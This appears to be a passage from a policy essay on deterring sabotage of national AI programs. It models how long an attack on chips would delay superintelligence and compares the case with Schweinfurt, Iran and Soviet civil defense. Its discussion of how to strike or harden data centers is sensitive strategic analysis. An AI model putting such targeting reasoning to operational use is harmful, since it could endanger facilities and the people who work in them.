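Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has made a more detailed estimate in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026), which summarizes a longer paper Choussat wrote before joining the center. The model measures progress by effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. It starts with the effective compute that a chosen milestone, such as superintelligence, would require. It then forecasts when the United States and China would reach that amount with and without an attack.

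The forecast uses three main inputs. A published projection of chip production gives the growth of global computing power. Epoch AI's data give each country's share, though Choussat uses other estimates for China and assumes its share falls from about 14% to 9% as export controls tighten. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, links computing power to software progress. Choussat then varies how much computing power an attack destroys, whether supply continues, whether the destruction is a single event, and how the government reacts.

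Overall, the delay is roughly one to five years. Losing existing chips alone, even 90% of them, made little difference to the timeline because new chips soon outnumbered the lost ones, as in the formula above. Interrupting the chip supply produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long. That effect shrank as a program approached its goal, because it had already installed most of the chips it needed. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years or less.

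In Choussat's scenarios, pooling the surviving chips offset much of the delay caused by an attack. Choussat assumes that the government gives nine-tenths of the country's remaining computing power to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancelled the delay in a scenario that combined lost chips with interrupted supply. When the damage was lighter, the leading company sometimes ended up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

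Suppose the leading company has 25% of the country's chips and, as Choussat assumes, uses 37% of its capacity to serve customers. It then does research with about 16% of the country's chips. If an attack destroys half of all the chips and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest, it does research with 45% of the original number, nearly three times as many as before. It would still have more chips for research than before unless the attack destroyed more than about 82% of the country's chips.

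A government can gain from pooling its companies' chips only once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the Americans. If it does so before an attack, it will have little left to pool afterward. The United States has several rival companies and a great deal of computing devoted to customers, so it has more left to pool but less practice in pooling it. Software written for Google's chips doesn't run unchanged on Nvidia's, and companies would have to trust a competitor or the government with their hardware. The model's instant transfer of 90% is therefore a best case for the defender.

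Several other assumptions favor the defender. The country keeps building through the attack at whatever cost, although Choussat notes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers that might be destroyed. The model covers only computing power, so it leaves out the loss of researchers, files and electricity. The delays would also be longer if AI accelerates software research less than the AI Futures Project expects, and Choussat accepts that the three-year limit depends on this acceleration. The result is best read as an estimate for a government that responds quickly and well.

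### Is a delay of years futile?

Choussat concludes that destroying chips can't prevent a determined state from eventually building superintelligence, but an attack could still be worthwhile for the delay it causes. If each month of delay is worth 1 unit to the rival, a one-year delay is worth 12 units and a five-year delay is worth 60. Under the rule set out at the beginning, an attack that costs the rival 30 units would be futile if it caused a one-year delay but worthwhile if it caused a five-year delay.

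Whether a delay of a few years would satisfy a rival depends on its goal. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is implausible that the threat of sabotage would permanently halt AI progress, but that slowing it might still be valuable. MIRI lists doubt that sabotage can deny progress among MAIM's main weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to gain some years, which a delay in the middle of Choussat's range would achieve. Proof that a program would recover in three years would discourage a rival that wanted to stop it permanently, but might encourage one that wanted only a three-year delay.

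An attack helps a rival overtake only if it delays the leader long enough for the rival to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how to verify a pause in AI development, estimates how quickly a trailing country would catch a leader that had stopped completely. A follower six months behind needs 12 months, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's advances and has less left to learn as it catches up. With as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. An attack that stopped the leader for eight months would therefore let the equally equipped follower overtake but leave the weaker one behind. These figures come from a single calibration of one model. An attack usually slows a program without stopping it, so the disruption would have to last longer in practice.

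A rival that fears what the leader might do with superintelligence may value delay even if it can't catch up. Choussat doubts that an attack would be worthwhile, because the attacked country would probably move its program into hardened sites under military control, pay less attention to safety and become more hostile to the attacker. In the rule's terms, each month of delay would be worth less to the attacker than it expected. A defending government could point this out without revealing anything about its program, though a rival might hear it as a threat.

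### The ball bearings of Schweinfurt

The American bombing of German ball-bearing factories in 1943 is a well-documented case of an attacker misjudging its target's ability to recover. Aircraft, tanks and guns all needed ball bearings, and plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's output. American planners expected that destroying those plants would cripple German arms production.

They were right about the concentration of the industry and about the immediate damage. After the first raid, on 17 August 1943, Schweinfurt's output in September fell to 35% of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German records at the end of the war. The second raid, on 14 October, also did severe damage. But the Americans lost about 60 bombers in that raid and did not attack the town again for four months.

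Germany used the time to reorganize. The government gave one official sweeping powers to requisition workers and materials, manufacturers spread production over more sites, and designers changed equipment to use fewer bearings or other kinds. Factories also drew on large stocks, and their machine tools had survived much better than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its level before the raids, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

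The planners had estimated how much of the output they could destroy, but the delay to the German war effort depended on how long the stocks would last and how easily designers could find substitutes. An AI program has similar reserves. A government can redirect chips from serving customers to research, and more efficient training methods let a developer do the same work with fewer chips. A rival that counts only the chips at the largest sites may overestimate the delay an attack would cause, as the planners did in 1943.

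Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote after the war that arms production would have come to a standstill within about four months if the Allies had kept up their attacks on the bearing industry. His claim is hard to test, and the attackers could not have sustained such losses at the time. Still, it suggests that the recovery depended on the pause in the attacks as well as on German ingenuity. It also suggests that the Germans could not have advertised their resilience beforehand, because much of it was improvised and the minister in charge had himself expected the worst.

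### Iran's claim that knowledge survives

Iran tried to persuade its enemies of something similar after Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told CBS News soon afterward that bombing could not wipe out the technology and science of enrichment, and that Iran could quickly repair the damage if it chose to. Other Iranian officials made the same point. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began another bombing campaign against Iran.

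Araghchi's statement was weak evidence on its own, since a government whose program was in ruins would have said the same thing. But its main point had independent support. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2025 that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months and that nobody could undo its knowledge. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

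The claim that knowledge survives is probably the best-supported part of Iran's position, but it did not deter a second campaign. One reason is that the claim is about whether a program can recover, while an attacker cares about how long recovery takes. If a strike delays the program by a year with little loss to the attacker, knowing that the other side will rebuild is a reason to plan another strike. Iran had also just shown that it could do only limited damage in return, which lowered the losses an attacker could expect. The case is limited evidence about resilience, because the 2026 war hit far more than nuclear sites and had broader aims than delay.

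Claiming that knowledge would survive an attack can also draw attention to the people who have it. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in the June 2025 war. An AI program that called its engineers' experience the key to its recovery would point to the one asset it could neither copy nor replace quickly.

### What a government can show beforehand

Spare parts are the easiest form of recovery to prove because they already exist and inspectors can count them. A government that stores them in many places can use the sampled list described earlier. Large transformers are a good choice because each costs around $10 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a gigawatt site, and having one in storage removes a wait of two and a half years. A fragile program could buy them too, but doing so would make it less fragile, so the evidence can't be entirely false. It would prove only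 that transformers would not be the bottleneck.

A stockpile of chips is a stronger signal but a much more expensive one. A reserve equal to 10% of the country's computing power would equal only about 3% a year later, because the rest of the stock would have grown more than threefold. The government would have to keep buying chips and leaving them idle, which slows the program it is trying to protect. Relying on chips that already serve customers would be cheaper. A rival can judge their number from outside, since a company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people must have a great many chips, and a weak program would struggle to fake so many users. But the rival can't see how quickly the government could take those chips over.

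Contracts for future deliveries can show that replacements are on order. A supplier could confirm them to an inspector, so the rival wouldn't have to rely on the government's word. But the supplier may be unable to deliver in a war, possibly because of the rival's own actions. Publishing contracts would also reveal which suppliers the program depends on most. If a country wants to show that its chip supply would survive, factories already running in several countries are better evidence than any contract, and satellites can see them.

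Drills can test the steps that take hours or weeks. Besides the training drills already described, a developer could have a crew replace a transformer while witnesses time it. A government could ask two competing companies to run a leading laboratory's training software on each other's chips for a week, which would show that pooling works and how much of the software has to change. To avoid revealing weak points, the witnesses could report only the total recovery time. No drill can rehearse the loss of a chip factory, and even a good drill is easier than the real event, because the staff know that nobody will attack them while they work.

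The hardest part of any claim about recovery is the assumption that no second attack will come. AWS's sites suffered further strikes while the company was still dealing with the first, and Schweinfurt recovered during a four-month lull. Whether a program gets such a lull depends on the rival, which knows its own intentions better than the defender does. A government can prove that it would rebuild within six months if left alone, but the rival may then decide to attack again during that time.

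## When a show of resilience raises suspicion

A government that shows its program would recover quickly from an attack wants a rival to believe that attacking would delay the program less. The same evidence may also change what the rival thinks the program is for. Because spare sites and protected backups are expensive, a nervous rival will wonder what the government is planning that it expects others to try to stop. Strategists disagree about which effect is stronger. American officials had a similar disagreement in the 1970s over Soviet preparations to survive a nuclear war.

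### The argument that it prevents an attack

The case for showing resilience has four premises.

1. A rival attacks only if it expects the delay to be worth more than the attack costs.
2. The rival overestimates the delay, because it doesn't know how quickly the program would recover.
3. Credible evidence would lower the estimate enough to make the attack futile.
4. The evidence would not make the rival value each month of delay more highly.

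Critics mostly dispute the fourth premise. If that premise holds, a credible show of resilience does no harm beyond any targets it reveals, because at worst it confirms what the rival already believed.

Resilience may also make the defender less likely to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. A government whose program would survive an attack has less reason to strike first, since it can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. False alarms are likely. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. If American sabotage then set China back two months instead of twenty, the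 Chinese government would be under less pressure to retaliate.

A government that relies on resilience also doesn't have to define which advances would justify sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think defining those advances is a serious problem for MAIM, because a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. In the alternative they describe, the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI development and make it difficult for a rival to judge how far the work had progressed or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

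Unlike a show of resilience, their alternative withholds information from a rival, which may then doubt that its attack would succeed but has no evidence that the attack would be futile. Wildeford and Delaney also count it as an advantage that the strategy keeps open "the option of decisive US victory", which a rival would see as the reason to attack.

### The argument that it provokes one

The opposing case also has four premises.

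1. A rival that fears domination relies on being able to sabotage the program if it has to.
2. Resilience takes away that ability and leaves the fear.
3. The rival can't observe intentions, so it infers them from what the government pays for, and a government planning a bid for dominance has the most reason to pay for resilience.
4. The rival therefore values delay more highly, and has reason to attack while an attack would still work.

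Hendrycks and Khoja give the strongest version of the third premise. They imagine a state that hardens its program, refuses demands for transparency and negotiation, and carries on after rivals have escalated in stages. Its rivals would then have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider more drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja also worry that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's program or stealing its models.

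Their accusation depends on the refusal and the earlier warnings as well as the hardening. A government that has heard strategists recommend sabotaging its data centers has an obvious reason to protect them, whatever it plans to do with its models. Hendrycks and Khoja separately advise against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, but they don't say how much hardening that would take.

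A rival could also look at what strategists recommend. For people who prefer mutual vulnerability to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney lists policies such as building data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into the program and would have less need for missiles. For people who prefer the race, Delaney lists policies such as hardening data centers and investing in distributed training. A Chinese analyst who had read both lists would have some reason to treat distributed training as a sign that the United States is racing.

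The two arguments differ on whether a show of resilience makes delay more valuable to the rival. In the earlier example, the rival had to give up 12 units to attack, and a witnessed test lowered the delay it expected an attack to cause from 17.6 months to 11.2. That was enough to deter the rival when it valued a month of delay at 1 unit. If the test also raised that value above 1.07 units, the rival would attack anyway.

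Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the program is a bid for dominance and an 80% chance that it is an ordinary program. A month of delay is worth 3 units to the rival in the first case and half a unit in the second, for a weighted average of 1 unit. Suppose also that 90% of programs bidding for dominance would stage the test. How much the rival can learn about intentions from the test then depends on the share of ordinary programs that would stage it too.

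| Ordinary programs that would stage the test | Chance that this program seeks dominance | Value of one month | Worth of the expected delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any test) | 20% | 1.00 | 17.6 | Attack pays |
| 80% | 22% | 1.05 | 11.7 | Attack is futile |
| 30% | 43% | 1.57 | 17.6 | Attack pays as much as before |
| 10% | 69% | 2.23 | 25.0 | Attack pays more than before |

The figures are invented and rest on the assumption that a program's ambitions are unrelated to its resilience. But they show that the same test can deter or provoke, depending on how normal such tests are.

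### What makes a claim suspicious

A claim is suspicious if few ordinary programs would make it, and implying hidden sites is one sign of this. The rival has to consider what those sites may be doing now as well as what they could restore after an attack. After North Korea showed its plant at Yongbyon, for instance, Hecker suspected that another, undisclosed plant might be making bomb fuel. Arnold points out that missing a real threat could be fatal to a state, while acting on a false one might only do it great harm. Leaders who reason this way will worry about a hidden site even if they think it probably doesn't exist.

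A measure is also more suspicious if it makes little commercial sense. A company might build in a second region to serve customers faster, even if no state threatened it. Few companies would put a frontier data center underground for commercial reasons, because, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, the size and heat of these buildings make that difficult. A recent attack can be an innocent reason to build underground, so the United Arab Emirates' interest in underground sites since the drone strikes is weak evidence of its ambitions.

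Timing can make a harmless precaution look threatening. If a developer moves copies of its weights to a vault every January, a rival learns almost nothing from the move. If the developer does so for the first time during a confrontation over Taiwan, the rival may conclude that the government is planning something it expects to provoke an attack, and would have little time to check. Governments can reduce this danger by holding drills on a published schedule, starting when tensions are low.

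The fourth warning sign, an announcement of unfinished protection, can provoke an attack even if it reveals nothing about intentions. Suppose an attack today would delay a program by 24 months and do the rival 12 units of harm. The rival sees a 30% chance of learning within a year that the program is a bid for dominance. If it is, each month of delay would be worth 3 units to the rival. Otherwise, delay is worth nothing to it. Attacking now would gain the rival 0.3 × 3 × 24 − 12, or 9.6 units on average. If it could still attack a year later, waiting would be better, because it would attack only if its fear proved justified, for an average gain of 0.3 × (72 − 12), or 18 units.

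Now suppose the government announces that a year from now, an attack would delay its program by only eight months. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × (24 − 12), or 3.6 units, so the rival does better by attacking at once. If the protection had been in place before the government announced it, the rival would have lost 4.8 units on average by attacking immediately, so it would have waited.

American planners noticed a similar danger in nuclear war. In 1978, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, circulated a review of civil defense. According to the summary attached to his *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, an American attack halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than one after the evacuation was complete.

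Keeping the work secret until it is done is only partly effective, because satellites can detect data center construction. Delaney expects defending American AI against sabotage to take a lot of time, effort and money, so the dangerous period could last for years. A government can at least keep the completion date private, since publishing it would give the rival a deadline. It can also start with measures that take days, such as storing checkpoints at a second site, which would be finished before a rival could act.

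### Four hard cases

A developer may build in several states because no single place has enough electricity. A rival can check this explanation against public records of grid shortages and nearby power plants. The sites are visible, and the developer would have chosen them even if it had no enemies. This is the least alarming kind of dispersal, but it is weak evidence of resilience, because sites chosen for their power supply may all be necessary to the same training run. A government could add a drill to show that training can continue without one of them. The drill would have no commercial purpose, but a company could reasonably want to know whether its training would survive a regional blackout.

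A government vault for model weights is harder to judge. Companies can store their own backups, so a rival will ask why the state wants copies. But the rival already assumes that copies exist, and an encrypted drive in a vault can't train anything. The vault becomes more worrying if it sits next to thousands of chips, or if the government takes sole custody of an unreleased model, since either would suggest the start of a military program. A published rule requiring every large developer to deposit a copy each year would make the deposits look routine.

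Training split among sites too small to monitor raises the most suspicion. Rahman's estimates suggest that a developer working this way would waste more than half its computing power at frontier scale. Volunteers accept the waste because they have no large data center. A government with several can't give that reason, so a rival would suspect it of hiding the run. Arnold lists decentralized development among the main obstacles to monitoring a rival, and notes that the AI-assisted verification tools that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope will solve the problem don't exist yet.

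Hundreds of small sites would be hard to destroy even if the rival had all the addresses, so a government that wanted them only for resilience could still answer the suspicion by committing to a list of them and letting the rival inspect a sample. If it refused, the rival would have good reason to think the purpose was concealment.

A government can boast of a secret backup whether or not one exists, so an unexplained boast shouldn't lower the delay the rival expects. A careful analyst would also hesitate to infer much from it about the government's intentions. But leaders who think that overlooking a real second program would be fatal may not dismiss it. The boast therefore creates some suspicion and almost no deterrence. If the backup is real, the government would do better to prove it or say nothing.

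### The dispute over Soviet civil defense

Civil defense means protecting a country's people and economy from attack. In the 1970s, the Soviet program included blast shelters, plans to evacuate cities and hardened command posts. Many Americans believed peace depended on neither superpower being able to survive a nuclear war, a view the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty seemed to reflect by limiting missile defenses. A country that prepared to survive might not be deterred. In April 1976, a joint committee of the U.S. Congress asked whether the Soviet interest in civil defense came from a willingness to wage nuclear war or a fear that American strength made war unavoidable.

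In 1976 the U.S. government asked Team B, a panel of outside experts led by the historian Richard Pipes, to reassess the intelligence on Soviet strategy. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that officials deliberately chose members known for a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held, and that the panel had only twelve weeks. Satellite photographs and recent emigrants had revealed a much larger civil defense effort than the agencies had estimated. Team B called this effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine, because it thought a government that accepted mutual deterrence would not spend so much on surviving a nuclear war. It also thought it no coincidence that the effort had grown just as an ABM treaty became likely, since the Soviet Union could expect to outdo the United States in shelters and evacuation once both sides gave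 up missile defense.

The intelligence agencies then studied the program together. Huntington (1977), in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, reported that the Soviet Union had shelters for about 110,000 leaders and at least 10 to 20% of its urban population. With a week's warning, it could cut deaths in a large American attack from 50–70 million to 5–10 million. But the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident in these defenses, and so would not take greater risks of nuclear attack because of them. Huntington predicted that both "alarmists" and "relaxers" would find support in the study.

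In 1978 the CIA published an unclassified version, *Soviet Civil Defense*. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarizes it. The CIA described a steady national program under military control, which had grown faster since the late 1960s but was not a crash effort. One of its aims was to convince potential enemies that they could not defeat the Soviet Union, which comes close to claiming that an attack would be futile. The CIA also found little protection for factories and little dispersal of industry. A later chapter of *The Effects of Nuclear War* adds that Soviet industry was becoming more concentrated, despite publicity about dispersing it. An American who believed the publicity would have been worrying about dispersal that was hardly happening.

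Experts disagreed even about what the measures could achieve. Boeing estimated that an attack would kill about 2% of the Soviet population if people fully carried out the evacuation plans and built improvised shelters. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the United States could kill 70 to 85 million people by aiming its reserve weapons at the evacuees. Unlike Boeing, which had assumed a fixed attack, the agency considered how an attacker would adapt.

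Analysts were just as divided over how to respond. The White House review in 1978 reported that some thought civil defense affected the balance of power, some thought it made no difference, and others thought it encouraged leaders to take risks by making nuclear war look survivable. The review added that exaggerated claims for civil defense could do more harm to stability than the program itself. Most agencies favored a policy of "equivalent survivability", under which roughly equal shares of each country would survive. The program that Huntington recommended to achieve it would have cost $1.6 billion over five years, against $700 million for continuing as before. The usual proposal was therefore to match the Soviet effort, not to attack it before it was complete. But an attack would have meant nuclear war, so this is weak evidence of what a rival would do if it could sabotage a program at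 low risk.

Even publishing findings on Soviet civil defense risked sending an unintended message. CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), an internal memo about whether to release them, warned that Soviet leaders would mainly ask why the United States was publishing such a study during arms control talks. It predicted that Soviet political writers would be more impressed by the study's publication than by its accuracy.

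### What the later evidence showed

Team B's interpretation influenced official estimates for some years. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American intelligence came to report that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

The Soviet civil defense program grew less than some had feared. In 1977 the agencies projected that shelters would hold 15 to 30% of the urban population by 1985. CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), an updated interagency assessment, put the figure at about 11% in 1984 and projected hardly any increase by 1994. Analysts also found no new civil defense initiatives in response to worsening relations after 1980, though they cautioned that their information was limited. Team B had thought a Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

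The 1986 assessment did support Team B on some points. The underground shelters for leaders in Moscow and other cities were more extensive than the agencies had suspected. Most of the agencies also believed that Soviet leaders saw civil defense as an advantage over the United States, though the State Department dissented. Soviet officials had told Westerners that the program was minor, while domestic publications stressed its importance. American suspicion was therefore partly a reaction to being misled.

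The best evidence about intentions came from interviews with former Soviet officials, which a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that a Soviet Defense Ministry study concluded in 1968 that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology held that survival was possible, but no one in the leadership believed it. This contradicts Pipes, who argued that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared side could win. The interviewees were recalling decades-old events and had some reason to present their side as cautious. They also admitted that the Soviet Union had sought superiority in missiles and had kept open the option of striking first if it detected American preparations to attack.

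According to the same interviews, Soviet analysts saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together, and reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy were useful only for striking first. Americans made the opposite mistake by taking Soviet protection as a sign of aggression.

Team B wrongly treated civil defense as nearly conclusive evidence of aggression, although a frightened government would have wanted it too. In the earlier table's terms, it assumed that very few ordinary governments would build such defenses. The Soviet program had several features that make a claim suspicious: it had no commercial purpose, much of it was secret, and it expanded at a delicate time. Although these features predicted American suspicion well, they were a poor guide to Soviet intentions. A government planning to show its resilience should therefore consider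 how a hostile panel with twelve weeks to review the evidence would interpret it, even if that interpretation would be wrong.

### Resilience with openness

Hendrycks and Khoja object most strongly to hardening combined with secrecy, so a government could show that its program would survive an attack while also disclosing what it was training, including the size of its largest runs and whether AI systems were doing research without human direction. The disclosure might lead a rival to place less value on each month of delay.

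This doesn't fully meet their objection, because they want rival projects to be vulnerable as well as visible. In their scheme, the threat of sabotage makes an agreement enforceable. A rival would gain little from being able to watch a bid for dominance that it could not stop.

Moderate resilience might satisfy both sides. Suppose again that an attack costs the rival 12 units, and that a month of delay is worth 1 unit while the program looks ordinary but 3 units if openness reveals a bid for dominance. A program that an attack would delay by between four and twelve months would then be safe unless it broke its word. But neither government knows these values precisely, and the defender would have to prove that its program was no more resilient than it admitted.

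The rival would also need to detect a breach in time to act. Arnold cites the possibility that AI could advance to superintelligence within days or even minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years. Quarterly inspections might be enough if the advance took months to years, but would be useless if it took days or minutes.

Arnold warns that watching a country's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets, so a rival's inspectors could help their own side catch up with the leader. A smaller gap would make the rival less afraid, but few leading countries would choose to reassure a rival this way. Disclosure might also frighten the rival. If a program really were close to letting AI do its research, showing this would give the rival more to gain from delaying it, so the program's government would probably refuse to show anything. Once other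 governments had begun disclosing, that refusal would alarm the rival too.

Openness about today's training also doesn't settle how a government will use the resulting AI. Delaney doubts that the United States could say or do anything beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Delaney raises the idea of building models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to create a successor without the same rule. But the United States might be unwilling to restrict itself so tightly, and China would need a way to check that the models had the rule.

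Finally, resilience makes openness harder. A government that can move its training among ten sites, instead of relying on one, has to let inspectors monitor all ten, including the spares, because it could begin an undeclared run at an idle site the day after an inspection.
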